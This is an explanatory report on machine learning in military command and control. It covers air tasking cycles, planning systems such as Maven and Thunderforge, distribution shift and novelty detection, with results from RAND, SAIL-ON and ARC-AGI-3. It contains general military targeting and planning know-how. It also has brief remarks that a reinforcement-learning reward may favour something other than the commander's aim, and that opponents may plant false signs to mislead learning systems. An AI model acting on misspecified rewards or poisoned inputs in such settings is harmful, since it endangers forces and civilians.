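# Command and control systems that keep learning: adaptation, training data and the risks of learning in mission planning

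## Command and control, mission planning and the machine learning used in them

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that support it. Mission planning is the part of C2 in which a staff decides which forces do what, where, when and with what support, to achieve the commander's objective. Staffs have had planning software for decades, but machine learning, meaning software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following only the rules a programmer wrote, is newer. Plans become outdated quickly in war because the weather changes, aircraft break down, and an opponent deliberately changes position, tactics and equipment. Software that learned from last year's conditions can become outdated too, which raises the question of whether it should keep learning while forces are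 using it, and what could go wrong if it does.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) divides command and control (C2) into planning, preparing, executing and assessing, which repeat and overlap throughout an operation. Planning starts from the objective because the objective determines why forces are acting. The commander then states an intent, which describes the purpose and the desired end state. Subordinates may change their own tasks to fit that intent, but only the superior commander may change the purpose. Planning software can likewise propose a different route or aircraft, but a person gives it the objective.

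A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan that a staff develops and compares with others. Suppose a staff must plan how to keep a port open while an opponent fires missiles at it. Intelligence officers estimate where the launchers are and how often they move. The staff drafts two COAs: send aircraft to destroy the launchers, or keep the aircraft near the port to shoot missiles down. Officers wargame each COA by working through their own action, the opponent's likely reaction and their counteraction, then compare the results for losses, fuel use and the chance of keeping the port open. The commander picks one, the staff turns it into orders, and units carry them out. The staff then assesses what happened and uses that assessment to begin the next round of planning.

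The length of a planning round depends on the kind of plan. Hammond, Dean and Delts (2025) report in *All According to Plan* that a contingency plan, which a headquarters writes in advance for a war that may not happen, still takes around 24 to 36 months. They attribute much of the trouble to plans being stored in Microsoft Office and PDF files, from which staffs must transfer the details into other systems. In November 2001, U.S. leaders reviewed their existing plan for invading Iraq, and updating it took about sixteen months. Crisis planning, which adapts such plans to events, has to move much faster, most clearly in air operations.

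### The air tasking cycle

The air tasking cycle is the routine an air headquarters uses to turn a commander's guidance into one day's flying. Its central product, the air tasking order, assigns missions for a 24-hour period. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the standard U.S. timetable.

| Stage | Hours before execution | What the staff produces |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive setting the day's priorities |
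| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan matching aircraft and weapons to targets, in sequence |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and its supporting instructions |
| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | Missions flown, with changes on the way |
| Assessment | During and after execution | Reports on effects, which feed the next target list |

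In the port example, the commander has already chosen to hunt launchers, and the day's directive gives that task priority for aircraft. Analysts nominate suspected launcher sites and officers rank them. Weaponeering means working out which weapons each target needs, and how many. Allocation then matches those weapons to aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. Staffs still compare alternatives at this stage, but on a smaller scale than whole COAs. If too few tankers are free, for example, planners redo the matching. The order sets call signs, times, routes and radio frequencies. Once the aircraft are flying, the headquarters may redirect some of them in response to crews' reports. If later photographs show that the launchers had already left, the next target list changes.

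The headquarters issues the finished order twelve hours before the first mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the planning cycle at 72 to 96 hours, and because a new order takes effect every day, a headquarters works on several at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) puts the usual number at five or more, ranging from one in early strategy discussions to one being assessed. A 2024 Air Force manual keeps essentially the same timetable.

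The 2016 doctrine attributes the three-day wait to time and distance, since ground crews must prepare aircraft and aircrews must plan their missions and fly in from distant airfields. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put more weight on the complexity of the matching and on poor tools, largely spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent with one another. Software can shorten only the staff's share of the wait. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to cut allocation from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. They base this estimate on the practice of parcel companies and on Army experience with ground targets. The air planning tool they describe does not exist yet.

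The wait causes problems when plans change late. The target list locks 36 hours before execution, and adding a mission after that can take aircraft, tankers and escorts away from many others. Only a few aircraft stand by to strike urgent targets within minutes, outside the deliberate plan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks wanted a couple of dozen known targets moved up the list and had to wait three or four days, which repeatedly frustrated him.

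### What a trained model is

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a model could estimate the fuel an aircraft burns as a × distance + b × load, where a and b are the parameters. To train the model, a computer starts with a guess for both, compares the model's predictions with the fuel used on past flights, and adjusts a and b slightly to reduce the total squared error. It repeats the comparison and adjustment until the error stops falling. If training gives 5 kilograms per kilometre for a and 200 kilograms per tonne of load for b, the model predicts that a 1,000-kilometre flight carrying 4 tonnes will burn 5,800 kilograms of fuel.

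When the planner enters a new distance and load, the model calculates a new figure, but a and b keep the values set in training. A model whose parameters do not change during use is called a fixed model, and it learns nothing from the questions it answers. If mechanics fit engines that burn a tenth less fuel, the model will still predict 5,800 kilograms for the same distance and load until someone trains it on newer flights. Large language models work on the same principle, but have billions of parameters instead of two.

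### Four kinds of planning software

Much planning software contains no trained model. An optimisation program searches for the plan with the best score among those that meet stated limits. In an illustrative case, aircraft A is worth 9 points on an escort mission and 8 on a patrol, while aircraft B is worth 7 and 2. Taking the best single pairing first, A on escort, leaves B on patrol and yields 11 points. The program instead puts A on patrol and B on escort, which yields 15. Formally, it maximises the sum of v(i,j) × x(i,j) over all aircraft i and missions j, where v is the value of a pairing, x is 1 if the plan uses that pairing and 0 if not, and no aircraft or mission may appear twice. Rule-based planners work from written knowledge, such as which smaller tasks make up a river crossing. Neither kind learns, so a person has to edit the values or the rules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco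 regard air allocation as mathematically the same problem that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve daily, though they concede that UPS does not deliver in contested territory. Unlike on a delivery round, an enemy there may try to make the values wrong.

Supervised models learn from examples that people have labeled with the right answer, such as aerial images with the vehicles marked. They give planners facts and forecasts more often than whole plans. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applied computer vision to drone video that analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching, the department's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A supervised model learns during training, and after release it labels new images without changing unless its developers retrain it.

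Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program controls a simulated force, receives a score, called the reward, for what happens, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring choices more likely. Many thousands of simulated missions produce a policy, a function that takes in a situation and returns an action. Developers write the reward, so training favors whatever it measures, which may differ from what the commander wants. The program could in principle keep learning from real missions, because each one has an outcome to score. But real missions are few and expensive, and their outcomes often take days to establish, so developers normally train the policy in simulation and field it as a fixed model.

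Large language models learn from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, and developers then train them to follow instructions. An agent is such a model running in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a database or a simulator, and uses the result to select its next step. An agent can appear to learn within a session because an officer's correction stays in the text the model is working from. However, the model's parameters do not change, and the correction is lost when the session ends unless the system stores it.

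A working system usually mixes these kinds. RAND's *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021) recommended hybrid approaches because C2 problems differ so much from one another. Its test cases were master air attack planning, sensor management and the recovery of missing personnel. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reached a similar view in July 2026. They would leave scheduling to algorithms made for it and give language models narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of an order for release to allies.

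### From CADET to the systems of late 2026

Early planning systems relied on knowledge that people had entered. From 1996 engineers at the Carnegie Group in Pittsburgh built CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, with funding from the U.S. Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It expanded an officer's outline of a course of action into a detailed schedule for a brigade, using stored rules to break large tasks into smaller ones and adding the enemy's probable reactions. In a blind test that its developers reported in 2005, nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, gave CADET's schedules and human staffs' schedules grades that did not differ statistically. The human schedules had taken about 16 person-hours each and CADET's about 0.4, including a retired officer's edits. JADE, the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution, which BBN Technologies had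 in prototype by 1999, planned the deployment of forces by retrieving past plans for similar missions and adapting them. Its library of old plans was a simple form of stored experience, which made JADE a little closer to a learning system than CADET. Project Maven introduced trained models. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the platform that grew out of Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the platform central to its targeting. In March 2025 the Pentagon ordered a planning system built around language models.

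The Maven Smart System platform gathers sensor reports, imagery, intelligence and the positions of friendly units into one continuously updated store, which staffs use to develop and rank targets. Once a person approves a target, the system sends it to an artillery unit with the firing order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit Maven with letting 20 people in 2022 do targeting work that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, though more than the software changed in those nineteen years. By early 2026, every U.S. combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or function, had licences. In May, Stanley reported more than 50,000 users and described heavy use in Operation Epic Fury, the U.S. campaign against Iran, in which American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with cutting targeting from days to seconds and, elsewhere in the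 same statement, with cutting the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours, but gave no method for either figure. The Pentagon is now making Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line.

Target development is only one stage of an air tasking cycle, and Maven does not run the other stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identified several newer Air Force tools, some of which use AI, but none that manages the whole cycle. The Theater Battle Management Core System, a decades-old program, still generates the air tasking order.

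Thunderforge is intended for a higher level of planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI the contract for the prototype, which includes Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. Defense One (2025) reported that the U.S. commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first, for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. AI agents run simulated wargames and refine the courses of action that planners propose, according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk. Evidence of Thunderforge's present use is thin. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported in October that both commands were using it, but the item summarises coverage of an eBook from Scale AI, the supplier.

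Staff officers also have GenAI.mil, a general platform for commercial language models. Stanley counted 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents on it in May. It is more an office tool than a planning tool, though the technology does not limit its agents to office work.

It is not publicly known whether any of these systems learns during use. Maven's store of facts changes by the minute, but new facts are inputs and do not change a model's parameters. Its engineers also revise the software by hand, working alongside the soldiers who use it. Stanley did not tell Congress whether operational data alter the models while a command is relying on them. Stanley's statement came closest to addressing this in its description of planned regional computing centres, which would suit fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower data, for instance to recognise equipment found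 in the Pacific or dialects in intercepted Middle Eastern communications. Stanley did not specify how often that would happen or who would test the result. The published descriptions of Thunderforge cover agents and simulations but not what happens to a planner's corrections after a session ends. According to Newsroom America, Scale AI's eBook lists model drift, a decline in accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, among the risks to manage, though a fixed model is at least as exposed to drift as one that keeps learning.

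## What it means for a command and control system to adapt

People use the word "adaptive" for at least five different changes in a C2 system. In the example of the port under missile attack, suppose new drone photographs show the launchers 40 kilometres from where the staff had marked them on its map. The staff can correct the map or send the aircraft somewhere else. It can have the planning software save the fact that the launchers left within twenty minutes of firing, for use on later nights, or have it retrain a forecasting model on many such records. The commander can also decide that the airfield beside the port now matters more than the port. All five respond to events, but only saving the record and retraining the model involve learning by the software.

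To keep them apart, write the plan as a function:

p = f(s, m, θ, g)

Here p is the plan and f is the procedure that produces it. s is the estimate of the situation, including where the launchers are and how many aircraft can fly. m is memory, the stored experience or written instructions that a model uses while planning. θ (theta) is the parameters, the numbers set by training, and g is the objective and the constraints on reaching it.

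| What changes | In the formula | At the port | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the situation | s | The launchers have moved | No |
| Plan | p, recomputed | Aircraft go to the new site | No |
| Memory | m | Past departures inform later plans | Yes, if drawn from experience |
| Parameters | θ | The forecast of departure times shifts | Yes, if drawn from experience |
| Objective and constraints | g | The airfield takes priority | No, the commander decides |

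A database can hold both s and m, so where the software stores an item doesn't determine which it is. A launcher's position belongs to s because it describes today's battle, while the fact that launchers usually leave within twenty minutes belongs to m because it would help plan a different day. By that test, Maven's constantly updated store of facts is mostly s.

It also matters whether a person or the software learns. An officer who reads the reports and writes a new rule into the software has learned something and reprogrammed the software. The software itself learns when it saves the cases and retrieves them later, or adjusts its parameters to fit them.

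A new plan is poor evidence that a system has learned. Some programs find a better plan from the same inputs when they run for longer, and a language model can answer the same question differently because it picks its words partly at random. A better test is to rerun an old situation with the same objective and computing time, repeating it enough times to average out chance. If the plans differ consistently from the earlier ones, m or θ has changed, or someone has altered the procedure.

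The commander keeps control of the objective, as in U.S. doctrine. *Considerations for Cross Domain/Mission Resource Allocation and Replanning* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2022) likewise says that changes made during an operation should support strategic objectives. Software can still learn to predict what a commander wants. When RAND surveyed AI experts for its 2021 study, experts said in twelve responses that algorithms can learn even weakly held preferences. But such a prediction consists of parameters. It is a guess about g that the commander can overrule.

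### A lost tanker and a new tactic

RAND's air attack planning study, part of the same 2021 work, shows how much a planner can do without learning. The task was the matching stage of the air tasking cycle, and the test case had 20 aircraft of five types at eight bases, four tankers and 50 candidate missions, each needing between one and seven aircraft. A plan's score was the total value of the missions it scheduled within 24 hours. A valid plan had to give each scheduled mission all its aircraft, stay within the tankers' fuel supply, and leave time for aircraft to return to base and rearm before flying again.

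RAND compared two ways to schedule missions, a heuristic (a rule of thumb) and an exact solver (a commercial optimisation program). The heuristic started with the most valuable mission and worked down the list, scheduling each one for which aircraft and fuel remained. It came within 17% of the best possible value in two seconds. The solver produced a better schedule after about ten minutes and came within 2% of the best possible value after ten hours.

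The two methods scheduled almost the same number of missions, 31 and 32. The heuristic achieved less value because it ignored the resources each mission needed, so it could assign many aircraft to a mission that was only slightly more important than others needing fewer. The solver also lined up start times so that missions in the same area could share a tanker. Each of its tanker flights refuelled 7.5 missions on average, compared with 2.6 for the heuristic.

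RAND gave both methods zero for learning. Ten hours of computing improved the solver's plan for that day, but nothing from that run would help it solve the next day's problem. The timings come from an ordinary computer from about 2020, and newer machines and solvers should be faster.

Now suppose a tanker breaks down. RAND assumed that all four stayed available throughout, so this is an illustration and not one of its results. For each tanker k, the solver can hold the constraint

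fuel promised from tanker k ≤ C(k) × a(k)

where C(k) is the fuel the tanker can give away, and a(k) is 1 if it can fly and 0 if it cannot. A planner changes a(4) from 1 to 0. Every plan that draws fuel from tanker 4 now breaks the constraint, so the solver looks for one that does not. The heuristic simply goes down its list again with three tankers. With either method, s becomes s′ and nothing else moves, so the new plan is p′ = f(s′, m, θ, g). This is replanning, and no learning takes place.

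On RAND's averages, losing one tanker flight would leave seven or eight missions without fuel in the solver's efficient plan, but only two or three in the heuristic's, so the solver's plan would need more repair. The solver may also need more time than the headquarters has, and RAND expected new information to force rapid replanning during the day. It therefore proposed giving the heuristic's quick plan to the solver as a starting point, to improve for as long as time allowed. On RAND's suitability scale, this combination scored 200, the heuristic alone 199 and the solver alone 176, so adding the solver to the heuristic barely improved the result on that scale. Johnson and colleagues add that forces a commander uses now may be needed for a later mission. A planner can also account for this by calculation, provided the later missions are included in the problem.

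Replanning does not help when the opponent changes its behaviour in a way that makes the planner's inputs wrong. RAND outlined a version of its solver that also limits risk, using a preset risk value for each mission based on how close it comes to enemy defences or sensors. If the opponent's air defence crews start keeping their radars off and waiting with mobile launchers far from their known sites, distance from those sites no longer predicts danger well.

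In an illustrative case, the staff caps risk at 10 and has aircraft for only one of two missions. Mission A is worth 80, with a listed risk of 4, and mission B is worth 60, with a listed risk of 6. The solver picks A. The new tactic has raised A's real risk to 15, which is over the cap, but the solver still uses the listed value of 4. Running it for ten hours would not change the result, because A is the highest-scoring plan permitted under the listed risks.

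If an intelligence officer notices the losses and types in new values, the staff has learned but the solver has not. The software itself would be learning if a trained model estimated risk from records of where aircraft came under fire and revised the estimate as records accumulated. The model's estimates could also be out of date if the records came from before the change of tactic, a problem researchers call distribution shift. RAND's solver also took mission length as given, so if an opponent found a way to delay aircraft, every schedule would be too tight until a person or a model corrected the figure.

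RAND also tried a case in which people deliberately changed the problem. Drawing each mission's aircraft from few bases may help when communications are poor, so RAND added a penalty for mixing bases. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the total value of the missions stayed the same. The solver produced a different plan because its users had changed g.

### Faster warnings in the Iran war

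An episode from 2026 is harder to classify. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee that May. On the first day of hostilities with Iran, a small team that the command had put together for different work realised that MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were at risk. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a crew. The team used AI bots to downgrade the material to secret and put it in the cockpit two to three seconds after detection. People were now "on the loop", supervising the process instead of carrying out each step.

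Conley told the senators that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days and mentioned supporting data, but gave no number or method. In the written *Statement for the Record* (2026), Conley acknowledges combat losses in the same period. Seck's press account, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026), reports that nine crew members used the bots, but in the official transcript an "MQ-9 crew" receives the intelligence. The transcript's version fits the rest of the sentence better.

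The gain in time is large, however many aircraft the tool saved. At an illustrative 300 kilometres per hour, an aircraft covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, and at most 250 metres in three seconds. Crews had been working from a value of s in the formula that was up to half an hour old, and the tool made it almost current. A crew could then use the same training and rules as before to turn away from a launcher.

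Conley's account gives no sign that the bots changed their parameters or stored experience from one day to the next, and a fixed model following fixed instructions could have done everything Conley described. The staff did adapt, since they saw a dangerous delay and built a way round it. The command also adapted as an organisation by letting software take over steps that people had performed, in a process that handles top-secret material, and giving those people a supervisory job. Fortune (2026) quoted Melissa Johnson, Special Operations Command's top acquisition official, describing a similar division of labour in which the purpose of AI was to enhance operators' judgment, not to replace it.

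In other wartime examples, people also changed their tools or found ways around them. When a communications outage threatened operations, Conley wrote, a team working remotely from Florida found other routes within hours. Lieutenant General Ferguson of Army Special Operations Command told the Senate Armed Services Committee that five weeks of war had probably produced about two years' worth of progress because units could adapt so quickly. Ferguson wanted troops to have legal authority to modify technology near the front without depending on a vendor. At U.S. Transportation Command, technologists worked beside operators and prototyped dozens of apps during the war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

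The answer is different if "the system" means all of C2, including its people and procedures as well as its equipment. The procedure for passing on warnings is then part of the system's memory. Experience on the first day changed that procedure, so the larger system learned even if none of its software did. Both descriptions are accurate, but it would be a mistake to cite this kind of organisational success as evidence for fielding software that learns.

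### Adaptive, agile and antifragile C2

Most theories of adaptive C2 concern the larger system. Roth and colleagues hold that continual adaptation to a changing environment is the defining characteristic of C2. But they also complained, according to Stanton and Baber's summary in *The ergonomics of command and control*, that inflexible software quickly becomes redundant as the demands on it change. Future systems should therefore adapt to new organisational structures and operational demands. Roth and colleagues accept that specific changes are difficult to predict, but think general kinds of change may be easier to anticipate.

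Ordinary design can still handle many changes. A programmer who expects tankers to break down sometimes can give planners a way to remove one, without knowing which tanker will fail or when. Learning becomes attractive when nobody anticipated even the kind of change that occurs.

Research on C2 agility covers more ground. David Alberts, a leading theorist of the subject, defines agility as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, list its six parts:

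- responsiveness, which is reacting in time
- flexibility, which is having more than one way to do a task
- versatility or robustness, which is performing acceptably when the task or conditions change
- resilience, which is recovering from damage
- adaptability, which is changing one's own organisation or structure
- innovativeness, which is finding new ways to do things

A planner that never learns can contribute to several of these. The two-second heuristic is responsive, and a plan with a spare tanker is resilient. Adaptability and innovativeness require something new, but the special operations team showed both using software that is not known to have learned. Alberts also rejects the idea that one form of organisation is always best. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reported Alberts's view that each situation has its own appropriate level of C2 maturity,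 on a scale from conflicted to what Alberts calls "edge" C2.

A handbook by Conley, Freeman and colleagues (a different Conley) applies the idea to commanders. They advise that when circumstances change significantly, the approach to C2 itself should probably change. Their example is Nelson at Trafalgar, whose new way of fighting required a new way of exercising command. The battle was in 1805, so agility in their sense does not require software of any kind, including software that learns.

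The "antifragile" proposal comes closest to requiring it. The writer Nassim Taleb coined the word for things that gain from disorder, whereas a resilient system only recovers. His mathematical version concerns how a system's gains or losses change with the size of a shock. Suppose, for illustration, that an antifragile system gains x² from a shock of size x, while a fragile one loses x². If every shock has size 1, the gain or loss is 1 each time. If the shocks alternate between 0 and 2, their average size is still 1, but the average gain or loss doubles to 2. Greater variation therefore helps the antifragile system, whose response curve is convex, and hurts the fragile one, whose curve is concave.

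Simpson and colleagues name three features that separate an antifragile C2 system from an agile one: it remembers what happened, it prepares for a harsher shock than the one it suffered, and it deliberately puts itself under stress. They regard machine learning as the basis for building these features into a machine, because a learning model can update itself from experience. In their design, feedback from planning, decisions and military action goes into new models. A "chaos team" invents extreme scenarios to make the models fail, and the developers work out why and retrain the models to cope with similar cases.

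So this theory implies that models should learn, but not that they must learn while a command is relying on them. The chaos team can work in simulation, and developers can then retrain the model and release a new version. Simpson and colleagues discuss models that form during operations, but warn that such a model would have far more data about its own side than about the enemy. They also describe operating one model while another trains.

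Simpson and colleagues do not think that frequent updates make a model safe. A model that leaves out something important will stay wrong however often developers update it. It may get better at handling familiar events while remaining brittle in rare ones, such as the outbreak of a major war. They would therefore limit what software may decide according to how much harm an error could do and how quickly the decision must be made. Automatic control may be worth the risk against incoming hypersonic missiles, but a decision to launch such missiles needs more context. They also want changes in training, structure and culture, because an organisation that punishes failure will learn little from failures it causes on purpose.

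The article proposes a design but does not report any trial of it. Simulated wargames like those planned for Thunderforge could now supply many extreme scenarios, but not those that nobody thought to simulate.

RAND's experts were divided on learning during use. They rated robustness, which RAND defined as giving reasonable outputs or failing gracefully in unexpected circumstances, as the most critical capability overall, with learning third. For problems with little data, twelve responses said it was important to keep adapting and learning during operations. For problems with high stakes, six warned that learning systems make trial-and-error mistakes that such settings cannot tolerate. The panel predates the use of language models in planning, but the conflict remains because a war can combine scarce data with high stakes. The case for software that learns is strongest when the staff cannot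 find a change and enter it by hand before the opponent changes again.

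## New situations and how quickly a model goes out of date

A staff's ability to keep up with an opponent by hand depends on what changes and how long the new conditions last. A model can lose accuracy without being altered, as the fuel model would if mechanics fitted new engines. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used.

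### Forms of distribution shift

Let x be the information a model receives, such as a radar track, and y the fact it has to predict, such as whether the track is hostile. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Under distribution shift, at least one of these differs between training and use.

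Sometimes familiar things occur in new proportions, so that only P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes. In an illustrative case, 90% of the launchers in the training images stand at fixed sites and 10% are on trucks. The model recognises 95% of the fixed launchers and 60% of those on trucks, or 91.5% overall. If the opponent puts half its launchers on trucks, the overall figure falls to 77.5%, although the model still recognises each kind as well as before.

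The same signs can also take on a new meaning, which changes P(y | x). Suppose that when fuel lorries appeared at a site, a launch used to follow eight times in ten. The opponent then starts using the same lorries to supply its infantry, and a launch follows only twice in ten. The photographs look the same as before, so checking them for anything unusual would find nothing.

Completely new objects and tactics produce inputs that the training data barely cover, if at all. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian missile crews unexpectedly limited their radar emissions, and the general threat from missiles and guns kept allied aircraft higher than planned, which made targets harder to locate. A model trained on earlier campaigns would have had little basis for estimating the danger.

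Rules of engagement, which state when forces may attack, can change while the battlefield stays the same. If the planning software stores them as constraints, an officer can edit the constraint and the software replans. But a model trained on past plans has learned the old rules from those plans. After a commander widens the no-strike zone around hospitals, the model may keep proposing attacks inside it that earlier commanders would have approved. A filter can block those proposals but cannot generate good replacements.

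Finally, the opponent may change because of one's own plans. After Ukraine had spent three years learning to intercept Russian drones, Russia made them faster, as Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, reported. The probabilities now depend on the planner's own choices. If a planner sends aircraft down the same valley every night because the records show it is safe, the opponent has a reason to move launchers there. Retraining on the losses that follow may only shift the aircraft to a second valley, and the launchers after them. (An opponent may also plant false signs to mislead a system that learns, which is a separate danger.)

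### How software detects a new situation

One way to detect novelty is to measure how far an input lies from past ones:

z = |x − μ| / σ

μ is the average of past values and σ their standard deviation, or typical spread. Suppose the missiles in the records have an average range of 50 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres. A missile that flies 51 kilometres scores 0.5, which is unremarkable, while one that flies 60 scores 5 and should raise an alarm. Chadwick and colleagues discuss the 51-kilometre case as a possible "nuisance novelty", a change that is technically new to the software but unlikely to matter.

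Software can also compare its predictions with results, which helps when familiar signs have changed their meaning. Suppose a planner expects to lose 2% of sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. Seven or more losses in 100 sorties would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand, so something has probably changed. At least one loss in ten sorties would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a change. Waiting for stronger evidence takes time and may lead to more lost aircraft, but a more sensitive alarm produces more false alarms. If software checks 50 quantities every day and each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, staff will get one false alarm every two days on average.

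A learning system can detect some changes only by trying actions it has learned to avoid. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a small grid world in which lava at first ends the run with a penalty and later becomes safe to cross. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never discover that it is now safe. A planner that routes aircraft around a defended valley could likewise keep doing so long after the defenders have left.

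A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Consider an illustrative classifier that sorts radar tracks into propeller drones and crewed aircraft by their speed v in kilometres per hour:

probability of crewed aircraft = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − 400)/50))

At 200 kilometres per hour, the classifier gives a 98% probability that the track is a drone. If the opponent introduces a jet-powered drone that flies at 600, the classifier gives a 98% probability that it is a crewed aircraft. At 700, the probability of the wrong answer rises above 99%. The formula only divides probability between two answers, so it cannot indicate that the object fits neither. A separate check for tracks that combine high speed with an unusually small radar reflection might catch the error.

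### DARPA's programme and later tests

In 2019 DARPA invited proposals for a research programme on this problem, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). According to *NovPhy* (2023), which describes one of the programme's test environments, SAIL-ON counted a situation as novel if it violated an assumption, stated or not, in an agent's model of the world. A missile can therefore be new to one agent and familiar to another. Some teams created novel situations and others built agents to detect, identify and adjust to them, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023).

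The programme sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Chadwick and colleagues, most of them from a U.S. Navy laboratory, matched these levels to a simulated mission in which an AI agent sends a fighter to destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. A longer missile range is a change in agents, and launchers that become mobile are a change in actions. If the launchers stop guarding the store and start hunting the fighter, their goals have changed. The levels do not rank novelties by how hard they are to detect.

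In Chadwick and colleagues' example, the agent succeeds as long as missile range stays constant. When the range grows, the launchers shoot down the fighter and then the other aircraft the agent keeps sending. They propose giving an agent 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for turning back in time and 0 for losing aircraft. The half point rewards an agent that recognises a problem it cannot solve. They used the mission to explain the problem and did not report agents' scores on it.

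Measured results came from board games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports a Monopoly evaluation in which an agent played trials of 100 games each against three standard opponents. Independent evaluators introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The agent's detection score ranged from 32% to about 90%, depending on the type of change and its difficulty. It won 76% of games when nothing changed. Detecting a change and playing well after it were clearly separate abilities. After difficult changes that introduced new classes of things, the agent scored 48% for detection but won 29% of games, while the best competing team won 43%. After difficult changes in how the game represented things, it scored 32% for detection but won 82% of games. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic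 Board Games* (2025) reports that the evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and did not publish the program that generated them, to keep teams from preparing for particular changes.

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested how fixed strategies perform when a game changes. They ran 30 strategies through the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and altered the payoffs in 20 ways. Average scores shifted significantly for 28 strategies, some of them upwards. The strategies that always cooperated or always defected varied most, from about 0.35 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is an even result. Tit-for-tat, an equally fixed rule that copies the opponent's last move, varied much less. Copying keeps the two players' totals close under almost any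 payoffs, so a steady score is not necessarily a winning one. Five rule changes in poker had less effect, moving the average match score by at most about 0.09. Kejriwal and colleagues present the results as evidence that agents need to learn, but they tested no learning agents, so the experiment doesn't show that learning would correct the weakness it found in fixed strategies.

Language models have recently improved very quickly at unfamiliar games. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a set of games without instructions whose rules and goal the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, examined 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found models that correctly observed what an action did but built a false theory of the game around it and kept acting on it. ARC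 Prize lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

One of the models in between, GPT-6 Astra, found a way to detect such errors in one game. In a version of the test that allowed it to write code, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what then happened, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because these games are deterministic, a single failed prediction proves a theory wrong. In war, the loss of an aircraft may only be bad luck, and a staff cannot replay events to check. ARC Prize also cautions that the games lack the complexity of the real world.

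### RAND's ratings and expert panel

In a 2021 study of machine learning in C2, RAND tried to measure how much harder real planning is than the games researchers use to develop AI. It rated ten games and ten C2 processes on ten characteristics, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). In every row below, a higher number means a harder problem.

| Characteristic | Chess | Airborne sensor management | Air attack planning |
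|---|---|---|---|
| Fast operational tempo | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast rate of environment change | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem complexity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of splitting the problem into parts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortage of data | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable results of actions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete information | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Operational risks and benefits | 0 | 3 | 3 |

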